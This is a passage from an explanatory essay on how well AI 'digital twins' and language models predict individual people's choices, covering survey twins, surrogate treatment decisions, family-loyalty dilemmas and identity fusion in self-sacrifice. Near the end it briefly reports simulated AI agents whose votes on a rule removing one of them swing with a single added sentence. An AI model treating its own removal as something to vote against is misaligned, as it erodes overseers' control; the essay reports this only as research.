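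Polling gives further evidence, though only about groups. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns), the polling firm Verasight compared digital twins with its own polls. The twins came within 2.1 points of the polls on approval of Donald Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result.

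For the benchmark *HugAgent* (2025), researchers at MIT and elsewhere interviewed people about healthcare, surveillance and housing density, then asked models to predict each person's current opinions and responses to new hypothetical situations. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) reports results for 54 participants. The best model correctly predicted 77.6% of current opinions but only 68.6% of responses to new situations. Participants agreed with their own earlier answers 85.7% of the time.

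Giving GPT-4o a person's own interview raised its accuracy on new situations from 39.8% to 63.1%. Longer interviews did not reliably improve accuracy further, and Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 59.0% as it received more rounds of conversation.

The healthcare questions suggest why new situations are hard to predict. GPT-4o was right only 49.4% of the time about whether someone's opinion would change, but when an opinion did change, it predicted the direction correctly 88.9% of the time. Similarly, a forecaster could easily guess that Anna will be less willing to report the culprit once she learns he is her brother, but struggle to guess whether that will be enough to keep her quiet.

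Accuracy also depends on who the person is. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. In Park and colleagues' study, the best twins' accuracy differed by 5.2 points between political groups, the same as the difference in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers. Richer data may therefore remove some of the unfairness, at least on familiar questions. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that, at the group level, the Pew Research Center's twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults.

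Park and colleagues' results deserve some extra caution because three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of people, and a fourth holds equity in it. The team designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. They have not released the interviews publicly, which makes their results harder to check than those of Peng and colleagues.

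### Relatives and life-sustaining treatment

To judge these systems fairly, we need a human comparison, and medicine provides one with much higher stakes than a $10 bonus. When a patient can't communicate, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. Researchers test how accurately relatives predict these wishes by giving a patient and a relative the same hypothetical scenarios, such as a coma after a stroke. The patient says whether they would want treatment, and the relative separately predicts the answer.

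*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a systematic review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs and 19,526 paired answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved life-saving or life-sustaining treatment. Relatives and other representatives were right 68% of the time overall, according to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*. They were right in 79% of cases when the scenario involved the patient's current health, but only 58% when it involved dementia. As with the *HugAgent* participants, predictions were less accurate for circumstances further from the present.

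Knowing the patient well seems to help less than one might expect. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* notes that the same review found no significant difference in accuracy between representatives chosen by patients and those assigned by law. Earlier conversations about treatment didn't significantly improve accuracy either. *I Wish I Knew* reports that such conversations mainly made people less likely to say they didn't know. Some smaller studies found otherwise. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which people who had discussed the patient's wishes were considerably more accurate.

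These percentages need a baseline as much as the twins' do. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered treatments for a stroke, and the representatives were right 76.5% of the time overall. The published counts show how little this means:

| Choice offered to the patient | Representatives' accuracy | Modal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
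| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| A standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

In all three cases, predicting the most common answer for every patient would have been more accurate than asking the representative. Representatives may still know something about patients' preferences, but in the first scenario only five of the 200 patients refused the drug, so personal knowledge could barely improve the predictions. On questions like these, though, a twin could predict more accurately than relatives without using any information about the patient.

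*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. So even a perfect record of what someone wanted last year may not match what they want now.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, and even a simple model based on demographics was more accurate than participants' partners. None of these was a language model. How impressive 70.6% is also depends on how divided the participants were. If 65% of them wanted resuscitation, the best model would have been less than six percentage points more accurate than predicting that everyone wanted it.

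There is much less evidence about language models. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on choices between cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, health limitations and cost. Its 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real patients' answers. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, reports that earlier work predicted average choices with about 70% accuracy, but describes predicting individual differences as an open question. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* likewise says that research has yet to show how AI compares with relatives. These studies therefore don't establish whether a language model predicts a real patient's wishes better than a relative does.

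Some ethicists doubt that personal data would help a "personalised patient preference predictor" (P4), a proposed language model fine-tuned on a patient's emails, posts and other writing. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that doctors can read anything the patient has written about their wishes themselves, and that without such writing the model can at best rely on correlations in the wider population.

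Many of the useful interviews in Park and colleagues' study contained facts from which the model could infer an answer the participant had not stated. As Marchegiani says, such an inference rests on patterns in the population, but these are patterns among people who share far more than an age and a postcode, so it can be more accurate than a demographic guess. That accuracy doesn't settle whether the guess respects the patient's own values, which is Marchegiani's deeper concern.

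*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to doubt how well AI systems can predict an individual's choices when lives are at stake. The study asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney and compared their answers with people's. People went against the majority in 17% of their answers, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. Showing the models one person's past choices barely improved their predictions of that person's other choices, although simple statistical methods learned much more from the same examples. The models were mostly from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

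Family ties were a particular problem in that study. When two patients differed only in how many relatives depended on them, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer dependants, contrary to most people. This result compares the model's own choices, not its predictions, with human judgements, and the dependants were the patient's relatives rather than the chooser's.

### What a test of loyalty would need

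None of these tests isolates loyalty. Park and colleagues' games did not compare how people treat a brother with how they treat a stranger. *HugAgent* covers only policy questions and notes among its limitations that interpersonal situations may work differently. Patients' wishes about treatment might partly reflect attachment, since some don't want to burden others. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project to build a language model that helps patients with such decisions, includes burden on others among the priorities it tracks. But the studies of relatives' predictions don't separate that motive from other motives.

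In Peng and colleagues' breakdown by topic, twins ranked people better on questions about conflict and helping others, and worse on questions where one answer looked more socially acceptable. Whether to report a brother's crime is a question of both kinds, so the breakdown gives tentative evidence both for and against twins predicting that choice well.

A twin could also score well on such a question without capturing how people differ in loyalty. In Waytz and colleagues' second survey, people's general willingness to report accounted for 63% of the variation in their ratings, and the culprit's relationship to them accounted for 17%. A twin that captured only these two effects would explain 80% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89 over all the ratings, even though it would predict that everyone favours family over strangers by the same amount.

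To test whether an AI twin can predict Anna's loyalty, researchers would have to ask her about both a stranger and her brother, and check whether the twin predicts the difference between her answers. They would also need to ask her again later, because the difference combines the inconsistency of both answers and so is less stable than either. The necessary information may already exist for some people, since participants in Park and colleagues' interviews were asked about their families and whether they or anyone they loved had ever been arrested.

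## Do language models expect people to protect those close to them?

A language model needs no information about a particular person to predict that people in general are less willing to report a brother than a stranger. Two studies from 2026 help to show whether models make that prediction, by changing the relationship in a scenario and keeping the rest the same. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* asked models what people do, but had very little human data to check the answers against. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) surveyed people as well as models, but asked the models for their own choices rather than for predictions.

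### A burglary by a best friend

Jiseon Kim and five colleagues published *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* in July 2026. In the paper, an imagined witness sees an assault, a fraud or a burglary at one of four levels of severity. Fraud, for example, ranges from padding a travel expense by $20 to padding a department's travel budget by $20,000.

With four levels of closeness, from stranger to family member, this makes 16 combinations. Kim's team wrote 27 versions of each and paired every version with three questions, about what is right, what people do and what the model does, which made 1,296 prompts. They gave these to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The models had to answer yes or no and give a reason.

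On average, the models answered "yes" to more than 90% of prompts asking whether reporting is right, and to more than 90% of those asking whether the model itself reports. The models answered "yes" only about half the time when asked whether people report. All six models said "yes" more often for serious crimes and less often for close relationships. Closeness made little difference to their judgements of what is right but a large difference to their predictions of what people do.

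In one prompt, a person witnesses their best friend prying open the doors of a home to steal its most valuable items. Asked whether it is right to report this, OpenAI's o3-mini answered yes, explaining that burglary can harm people and that personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act. Asked whether people report it, the model answered no, explaining that loyalty and the conflict of betraying a friend may override the impulse to report.

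These two answers are consistent, since people often fail to do what they think is right. But the "no" may still be a bad prediction. The Americans in Waytz and colleagues' second survey rated their willingness to report a close friend at 4.31 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, so a flat "no" is hard to justify for a burglary this serious.

The yes-or-no format also makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose 60% of people would report a stranger for some crime and 40% would report a friend. A perfect forecaster would answer "yes" to every prompt about a stranger and "no" to every prompt about a friend. Its share of "yes" answers would fall from 100% to 0%, although the real difference is only 20 percentage points. If the true figures were 90% and 60%, the same forecaster would answer "yes" every time, and its answers would not show the 30-point difference. The models' average of about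 50% is therefore the share of prompts they answered with "yes", not an estimate of how many people would report. Asking for a percentage would avoid this problem.

How often models predict reporting also depends heavily on the model. Kim's team ran a smaller test on four versions of OLMo, a family of open models. The share of "yes" answers to "Do people report it in that situation?" ranged from 11% to 78%, so the versions can't all be accurate about the same people. One version predicted reporting more often (75%) than it rated reporting as right (58%).

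### What the models' reasons show

Kim's team also analysed the reasons the models gave, using a dictionary that sorts words by moral value. In o3-mini's prediction about the burglary, the dictionary assigned "loyalty" and "betraying" to loyalty and "illegal" to authority, so loyalty's share was 67%. In the same model's judgement of what is right, loyalty's share was 0% and fairness's was 60%. Across the models, loyalty words were more common in predictions than in judgements of what is right, and more common when the answer was not to report.

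Word counts are weak evidence about why a model gave an answer. The average reason contained fewer than six matching words, so a single word can change the shares a lot. The dictionary also lists "family" as a loyalty word, so a reason that mentions that the culprit is a family member scores higher on loyalty, whatever it argues. The researchers found similar patterns with a trained text classifier, so the dictionary alone is less likely to have produced the result.

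The share of loyalty words in the models' predictions rose with closeness and fell with the severity of the crime. This suggests that loyalty matters less in the predictions when the crime is serious. By contrast, Weidman and colleagues found that people favoured those close to them more strongly as offences grew worse. However, Kim's team estimated the effects of closeness and severity separately, so their analysis can't show whether the predicted gap between relatives and strangers widens or narrows as crimes become more serious.

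### The check against human answers

Kim's team compared the models' predictions with human answers to 80 of the scenarios. The rank correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the cases, averaged 0.94. On its face, this suggests the models predict people's behaviour very well.

But the four annotators judged whether each case *should* be reported, whereas the models predicted whether people *do* report it. These moral judgements and predictions can correlate strongly just because both rise with the severity of the crime. A model that correctly ranks a beating above a shove will match the annotators' order fairly well even if it is wrong about how many people would report either.

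The annotators were not a sample of the public either. The paper describes them as hired by the research team in its account of the method, but as members of the team in its ethics statement. All four agreed in 61% of cases. Correlations as high as 0.94 would be hard to reach with yes-or-no answers to single cases, so the researchers probably compared averages over groups of cases, which hide much of the disagreement.

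Even if the results are taken at face value, the models matched the rank order much better than the actual percentages. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest rank correlation of the six models, at 0.98, but also the largest average error, at 39 percentage points. The average error across all six was 25 points.

According to the paper's limitations section, the study includes no human responses for its scenarios and so can't directly assess how accurately the predictions track real behaviour. The models' reproduction of two trends from earlier surveys doesn't establish that accuracy, because anyone familiar with those surveys, or with ordinary life, could also have stated the trends.

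### Predictions and choices

In all six models, answers to "Do you report it?" resembled judgements of what is right much more than predictions of what people do. *Mind the Gap*, an earlier version of the study, also found this difference with four other questions: "Would you report it?", "Do you think I would report it?", "Would people in that position report it?" and "Would you advise them to report it?" Reporting rates were consistently much lower when models predicted human decisions than when they answered for themselves.

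Older models had a similar preference in other dilemmas. *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025) describes a 2024 evaluation in which models put truth ahead of loyalty in 93.48% of cases.

A researcher who uses a chatbot as a stand-in for people and asks it "Would you report your brother?" a hundred times will probably get nearly a hundred "yes" answers, even if the same chatbot would answer "no" when asked whether people report their brothers. Asking "Do you think I would report my brother?" comes closer to predicting an individual, but a model that knows nothing about the user can only answer for people in general.

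It isn't necessarily a fault for a model to choose differently from how it predicts people will. An honest person can expect most people to lie on a form and still fill it in truthfully. A chatbot also has no brother, so its "decision" is only a statement about an imagined case and may reflect post-training. Kim's team are more concerned that a model that recommends reporting a brother, while predicting that hardly anyone would, may give advice that people find detached from their lives. They also argue that consistently giving loyalty little weight is "culturally selective", because some moral traditions treat duties to relatives as part of what is right rather than a temptation to do wrong.

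### When the hostages are family

Sauter and Schirmer started from dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as "Do not kill". In one, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers then made up to three separate changes to each dilemma:

- The relational version replaces the hostages with "your family".
- The emotional version adds the hostages' terrified screams.
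- The consequentialist version spells out that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.

They measured the effect of each change with the contextual preference shift (CPS):

CPS = P(breaking the rule in the changed version) − P(breaking the rule in the original)

They estimated these probabilities by giving each model each version 60 times, varying the wording of the question and the order of the options. If 18 of a model's 60 answers are to kill the leader when the hostages are strangers, and 24 of 60 are when the hostages are family, the shift is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. A positive shift means the change makes breaking the rule more likely.

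Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models and surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. Each person saw only one version of each scenario, so about 33 people judged each version. The researchers published the models' shifts for each company, and averaging those figures over the 22 models allows a comparison:

| Change to the scenario | People's shift (20 scenarios) | 95% interval for people | Models' average shift (108 scenarios) |
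|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences spelled out | 0.083 | 0.04 to 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Suffering described vividly | 0.105 | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Stranger replaced by someone close | 0.122 | 0.05 to 0.19 | 0.05 |

People's choices shifted most when the scenario involved someone close to them, while the models' choices shifted least. The models' average relational shift was less than half of people's. The two columns cover different sets of scenarios, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The human survey drew on four moral rules, and the models' average relational shifts for scenarios under those rules were only 0.04 to 0.08.

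The order of the human shifts is much less certain, because the three intervals overlap almost completely. Participants were also told to go with their gut feeling, which may have strengthened the effects of family and emotion and weakened the effect of consequences. 86% of the participants had a European cultural background, and 71% were under 35. The survey recorded only hypothetical choices.

The relational shift also varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, the only models in the study known to have more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had an average shift of 0.107, close to people's. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 0.031. When GPT-5.1 was allowed to reason before answering, its shift fell from 0.047 to 0.033, further from people's.

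### Matching people scenario by scenario

A model can match people's average shift and still get individual scenarios wrong, because its errors can cancel out. Sauter and Schirmer therefore correlated each model's shifts with people's across the 20 scenarios. For the relational changes, the correlation was 0.43 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.09 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.03 for GPT-5.1. The highest was 0.47, for the small model Qwen2-7B.

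These figures don't show which model is best. With only 20 scenarios, a correlation must exceed about 0.45 to be clearly different from zero at the usual 5% level. Only Qwen2-7B's does, and about one of 22 models would pass by chance. But 18 of the 22 correlations are positive, and their average is 0.18, so the models may have a slight tendency to shift in the same scenarios as people.

The human data also limit how high the correlations could go. With about 33 people per version, the measured shift for each scenario has a typical sampling error of around 0.11. The published figures imply that the measured shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.16 across scenarios, so nearly half of their variance was noise (0.11² out of 0.16²). Even a model that predicted every true shift exactly would reach a correlation of only about 0.7. A survey with more people per version would reduce this noise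 and test the models more fairly.

Individual scenarios show roughly where models and people differ. People's choices shifted strongly when the relationship made them a carer instead of an observer, as when they could break the law for a parent rather than a stranger. Many models shifted less or inconsistently here. When a family tie didn't override a professional duty, people shifted little, but models often shifted anyway. When a scenario included an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, all three changes shifted people's choices a great deal but hardly affected the models'. A forecaster relying on the models' choices would therefore underestimate loyalty in some situations and overestimate it in others.

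All of these figures describe what the models chose. Sauter and Schirmer didn't ask any model what most people would do if their family were taken hostage, so a low correlation with people's shifts doesn't show that the models predict people badly. Kim's team found that relationships matter much more in models' predictions than in their own decisions, so the same 22 models might do better if researchers asked them to predict people's choices.

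A model's own choice is also easy to change. Sauter and Schirmer recorded how Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity differed between the original and relational versions of the training scenarios. They could strengthen or remove the model's relational shift by adding or subtracting that difference while it processed new scenarios. The model's ordinary relational shift therefore reflects how its developers happened to train it, and is little evidence of how well it could predict people.

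Together, the two studies show that language models can describe people's general tendency to protect those close to them. The studies do little to test whether models can estimate how strong this tendency is, and they don't test whether models can identify who departs from it.

### Countries with stronger family duties

Kim's team asked their questions in English about "people" in general, without naming a country. The correct answer could differ between countries, depending on what people there think they owe to friends and relatives. Fons Trompenaars and Charles Hampden-Turner studied this with a dilemma about testifying for a friend. In the version given in *Universalism versus particularism through ESS lenses*, the friend was responsible for workplace safety but was drinking beer with you on duty when an employee was injured, and you are the only witness. Among managers, 90% in Germany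 and 89% in Sweden said that the friend had no right to expect protection.

Researchers could ask a model to forecast these percentages for many countries, although the published results may already be in its training data. The managers' answers are also moral judgements, not reports of what they would do.

The closest existing test asked models to estimate people's values rather than their decisions. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of moral norms in 48 countries with survey answers from about 90,000 people. Loyalty was one of the six values in the survey. The models were more accurate for Western societies than for others, and did especially badly for the Middle East. Its preprint, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, reports that OpenAI's GPT models overestimated some values,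 especially care, and underestimated others, especially purity.

"Loyalty" in this kind of survey covers more than protecting a brother. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same six values and describes loyalty as cooperating with one's own group and competing with others. One statement participants rate is that children should learn to be loyal to their country. A patriot might agree strongly and still report his brother, so a forecaster who knew a country's exact loyalty score still wouldn't know how many people there would stay silent.

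Haslett and colleagues gave this questionnaire and part of the World Values Survey, a large international survey, to ten American and ten Chinese models. All 20 answered more like American participants than like Chinese ones. On the moral questionnaire, the models' answers were about 0.175 more similar to Americans' than to Chinese participants', on a scale from −1 to 1. Asking in the comparison group's language raised the similarity by only 0.017, and telling the model that it came from that group's country raised it by 0.014. Adding "You are from China" to a prompt is therefore unlikely to make a model predict Chinese participants' answers well.

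Chinese participants rated the loyalty statements highly, but the models' American slant came mostly from the statements about care, which Americans and models both rated much higher than Chinese participants did. On loyalty, the models matched neither group well. When the researchers left out the loyalty statements, the models' answers became more similar to those of people from both countries.

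Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tested a dilemma much closer to Anna's. The user has discovered that a close family member is seriously harming people outside the family, and that reporting it would destroy this person's life and shame the whole family. Jeripity Venkata gave this and nine other dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for users from ten countries. Two other AI models scored the advice from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first), and he compared the scores with World Values Survey answers from those countries.

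On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the local survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. The family-reporting dilemma was among the eight where the advice was clearly more individualist. Japan was the exception, with advice 0.43 points *less* individualist than the survey answers. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-minded society.

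The comparison is weakest for the most relevant dilemma, whether to report a relative. The study took its local standard for that dilemma from a survey question about obedience, but someone can value obedience highly and still report a violent uncle. Scoring reporting as individualist is also odd, because its purpose is to protect other people. The study measured advice rather than predictions, and Kim's results suggest that a model can advise a user to report a relative while expecting most people to stay silent. If the same slant carried over to predictions, models would expect too little family loyalty in Nigeria and too much in Japan. To find out, researchers would need to ask both models and residents what share of people in each country would report a brother.

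## Can AI systems predict who will sacrifice themselves?

Psychologists can partly predict who *says* they would die for a person or group they are attached to, and a recent AI system estimates the relevant trait from a person's writing. But there is no known study in which an AI system predicted that a particular person would actually make a serious sacrifice for someone they loved.

### Identity fusion

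Identity fusion is a feeling of oneness with a group. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* explains that people can also fuse with an individual or a value. In the simplest test, people choose from five drawings of two circles, labelled "self" and "group", that range from separate to completely overlapping. Those who choose complete overlap count as fused.

Swann et al. (2010) gave this test to Spaniards, about 38% of whom were fused with Spain. The participants then imagined one of four dilemmas based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published counts, compare the modal baseline with a forecaster who predicts that every fused person will choose to die and nobody else will.

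| What participants could do | Fused people who chose to die | Others who chose to die | Accuracy using fusion | Modal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in front of the trolley to save five Spaniards (62 people) | 75% | 24% | 76% | 56% |
| Jump to save five Europeans, divert the trolley onto one Spaniard, or do nothing (207 people) | 63% | 24% | 71% | 60% |
| Jump to save five Europeans, jump to save five Americans, or do nothing (66 people) | 88% | 10% | 89% | 61% |
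| Take another Spaniard's place in a fatal jump that will kill five terrorists (171 people) | 63% | 4% | 85% | 76% |

Asking one question about fusion therefore improved accuracy by 9 to 29 percentage points. A standard measure of how strongly people identified with Spain did not predict their choices. Nobody chose to die for the Americans. In the last dilemma, the same number of people die whoever jumps, so a forecaster who only counted lives would see no reason for anyone to step in.

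These answers are stated intentions. Participants had also described their bond with Spain just before the dilemma, which may have encouraged them to give answers consistent with that description. Later studies found similar patterns elsewhere. *The Radicalization of Brexit Activists* reports that fused activists were more willing than others to die for fellow activists in an imagined case. In *What Makes a Group Worth Dying for?*, Swann, Buhrmester and colleagues found that fused people in many countries tended to endorse extreme sacrifices.

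Most people think it is right to sacrifice oneself for others, but far fewer say they would do it. *Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice* (Swann, Gómez and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments with Spanish students. In the first, 90% of 41 students said that dying was more moral than letting five Spaniards die. In later experiments, only 22% to 31% chose to die when they had to switch a train onto their own track. When the train was already heading for them, and they could survive only by luring other Spaniards to their deaths, 50% to 62% chose to die. A language model that predicted people would choose what is right would greatly overestimate how many chose to die in both situations.

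Strongly and weakly fused students also gave different reasons for choosing to die. When Swann and colleagues asked some students to think aloud, the strongly fused ones spoke of their distress at the group's plight, and the weakly fused ones said that five lives are worth more than one. As with Williams's husband, these reasons help predict the next choice. In another experiment, weakly fused students were more willing to die for five Spaniards than for one, while the number made no difference to strongly fused students.

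With a ten-second time limit, the share who chose to die rose from 68% to 100% among strongly fused students and fell from 49% to 7% among weakly fused students. Fusion may therefore predict self-sacrifice better in an emergency than in an unhurried survey. These figures exclude students who answered too slowly in the hurried group or too quickly in the unhurried group, and the effect was slightly weaker with them included.

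Some evidence links fusion to actual sacrifices. Swann and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which strongly fused Spaniards gave more of their own money to Spaniards in need. *Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members* describes research on frontline fighters in Iraq, where those who expressed the greatest willingness to sacrifice had also suffered the most casualties. That comparison can't be used to predict which fighter will die, and heavy losses may have made the survivors more willing. A forecaster also can't assume that people put family first. *Engaging in extreme activism in support of others' political struggles* cites a finding that about half of a group of Libyan rebels were more fused with their battalion than with their family.

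### People who have risked their lives

The trolley dilemmas were hypothetical, as was Levy and Lo's question about risking death for a relative. *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought* (Rand and Epstein, 2014) studied real decisions, using press interviews with 51 recipients of the Carnegie Medal, which is awarded to civilians in the United States and Canada who risk their lives to save others. One recipient, a 21-year-old student who rescued a woman from a car in a flash flood, was thankful that she "was able to act and not think about it".

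Online raters scored each rescuer's account of the decision from 1 (fast and intuitive) to 7 (slow and reasoned). The average was 2.61, and 92% fell on the intuitive side of the midpoint. Ordinary people's descriptions averaged 2.84 for intuitive decisions and 6.23 for carefully reasoned ones. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain this result. Other raters estimated that 36 of the 51 rescuers had at least a minute to act, and those rescuers' accounts were still far more intuitive than the descriptions of reasoned decisions.

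Rand and Epstein acknowledge that rescuers may misremember what they were thinking and that journalists choose which interviews to publish. Rescuers who died gave no interviews, and *Psychopathy to Altruism* notes that 12 of the 94 medallists of 2016 died. A decision that feels instant may also rest on years of preparation. *Situational awareness and situational heroism* describes a rescuer in the 2019 London Bridge attack who said he had taught himself to override his fear when someone else was in need.

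The bigger problem for a forecaster is that the study includes no bystanders. If bystanders also decide without thinking, fast decisions don't distinguish rescuers from anyone else. The time-limit experiment suggests this is possible, because weakly fused students under time pressure mostly saved themselves. The study also provides little evidence about loyalty, because it concerns the rescue of strangers. The medal's rules exclude anyone responsible for the victim's safety, which probably rules out most parents who save their own child.

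### Estimating fusion from writing

Wright, An and Ahn (2025), in *Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS)*, built an AI system that estimates fusion from what a person writes. It relies on the idea that fused people use words for themselves and words for their group almost interchangeably. Suppose someone writes about their country, "I will never give in, and my country won't either." The system then works as follows:

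1. It hides "I" and uses ModernBERT, a language model that fills in missing words, to find how probable group words such as "we" would be in the gap.
2. It hides the group words, here "country", and finds how probable "I" or "me" would be there.
3. It hides the group words again and finds how probable family words such as "brother" would be.
4. It adds other information about the text, including counts of certain types of word and a numerical summary of the meaning.
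5. A random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, turns all of this into an estimated fusion score.

In the first three steps, the system takes the square root of each candidate word's probability, adds the roots together and averages the totals over all the gaps. If "we" has a probability of 0.04 and "us" has 0.01, the gap scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The system then combines the results of the first two steps, *a* and *b*, as

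2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

which is high only if both are high. If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, the result is 0.15, compared with an ordinary average of 0.2.

An older method, used in *Assessing Violence Risk among Far-Right Extremists*, looks for family words, such as members calling each other "brothers". Wright and colleagues compared its fusion measure with people's questionnaire scores and found almost no correlation (−0.02).

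The questionnaire has seven statements, such as "I am one with my country", and people rate each from 1 to 7. The researchers trained their system on essays by American online workers about their country, religion or university, and on some artificial texts. On essays held back from training, the system's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.63 with people's questionnaire scores. On a separate set of 97 essays about universities, the correlation was 0.69 for the system and 0.63 for the only human reader tested.

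General-purpose language models did at least as well as the purpose-built system at sorting the writers of those 97 essays into low, medium and high fusion. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which could look up similar essays with known scores, both scored 0.59 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. The purpose-built system scored at most 0.56 and the human reader 0.46. A capable chatbot with good examples may therefore be able to estimate fusion without special software.

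The paper also reports an improvement of more than 240% in predicting "violence risk", but the system was sorting passages from 15 manifestos into violent, extreme and moderate, not predicting who would become violent. F1 rose from 0.18 with the older method to 0.62, but most of that gain came from feeding the older method's output into a random forest, which reached 0.53 without the new fusion measures. Passages from the same manifesto could appear in both the training and test data, so the system may partly have learned to recognise each author's style.

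### Tests on new writers

*Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence* (Wright, Lane and Shults, 2026) tested the score on people outside the United States. In the first dataset, 85 people in the UK and Singapore had written about converting to a religion or renewing their faith. The researchers filtered out short answers in six ways, which left samples of 21 to 58 people, and found rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.55. The second dataset, interviews with 33 churchgoers in Singapore, gave a correlation of 0.37.

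A score with a correlation of 0.31 ranks two randomly chosen people correctly about 60% of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.55 does so about 69% of the time. These figures are imprecise because the samples are small. With 33 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from just above 0 to about 0.6. The score did better than three older methods, but the researchers didn't compare its average error of 1.1 to 1.8 points with the error from giving everyone the average score.

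The researchers also applied the score to 18 texts, mostly by people who had carried out violent attacks. They expected the four texts driven by personal grievance, such as those of the Columbine killers, to show less fusion than the 14 driven by ideology, because the grievance-driven writers had no wider group to fuse with. Instead, the two sets scored about the same, with the grievance texts marginally higher.

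The researchers conclude that aggrieved people can be fused in a different way, by seeing others as versions of themselves. But the score may instead reflect something else, such as intense writing about oneself. The data can't show which explanation is right, because these writers left no questionnaire scores to compare with the results. The study also has no comparison group of people who wrote similar texts and harmed nobody.

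CulturePulse funded the study, and all three authors have ties to the company. Lane, its chief executive, and Shults, its chief research officer, co-founded it, and Wright interned there. Wright and colleagues present the score as a tool for detecting extremism online, so tests by independent researchers would be valuable.

Even a perfect version of the score would predict only how people answer a questionnaire. In the first dilemma of Swann et al., fusion correlated at 0.50 with choosing to die. If the score correlates at 0.4 with fusion, and the writing reveals nothing else relevant, the score would correlate with that choice at about 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which accounts for 4% of the variation in what people *say* they would do. It probably predicts what they actually do less well.

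Asking a language model whether it would be willing to be sacrificed is no substitute for predicting who will sacrifice themselves, because its answer can depend heavily on wording. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), AI agents in a simulated community voted on a rule that could remove one of them. The agent facing removal voted for the rule 91% of the time when the proposal included one added sentence, and 2.5% of the time when it included a different one.

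### Why rare acts are hard to predict

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 person in 10,000 will sacrifice themselves for someone, and that an AI test is right 90% of the time both for people who will and for people who won't. Among 10,000 people, the test would wrongly flag about 1,000 of the 9,999 who won't, and it would have a 90% chance of flagging the one who will. Anyone it flags would therefore have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the sacrifice.

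Always predicting "no", the modal baseline, is right 99.99% of the time, compared with 90% for the test, but it identifies no one who will make the sacrifice. The test could wrongly flag only about 1 in 11,000 of the people who won't make the sacrifice if half of its flags are to be correct.

Some real acts are even rarer. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023) estimates that roughly 1 American in 5 million is recognized as a heroic rescuer in a year. About 17 in a million give a kidney to a particular person.

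But these rates are low partly because few people ever face a choice like whether to enter a burning house to save someone they love. If half of the people who faced that choice would go in, the same test would be correct for 90% of those it flagged. Forecasting what someone would do in a given emergency is therefore much easier than picking future rescuers out of a whole population.

### Predicting real acts

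The study by Rhoads and colleagues comes closest to a test on real sacrifices. They compared 347 people who had made a sacrifice or taken a risk for others with 207 who hadn't. The first group included 27 Carnegie medallists and 68 people who had given a kidney to a particular person. They then trained a statistical classifier, not a language model, on personality and decision measures from 275 participants.

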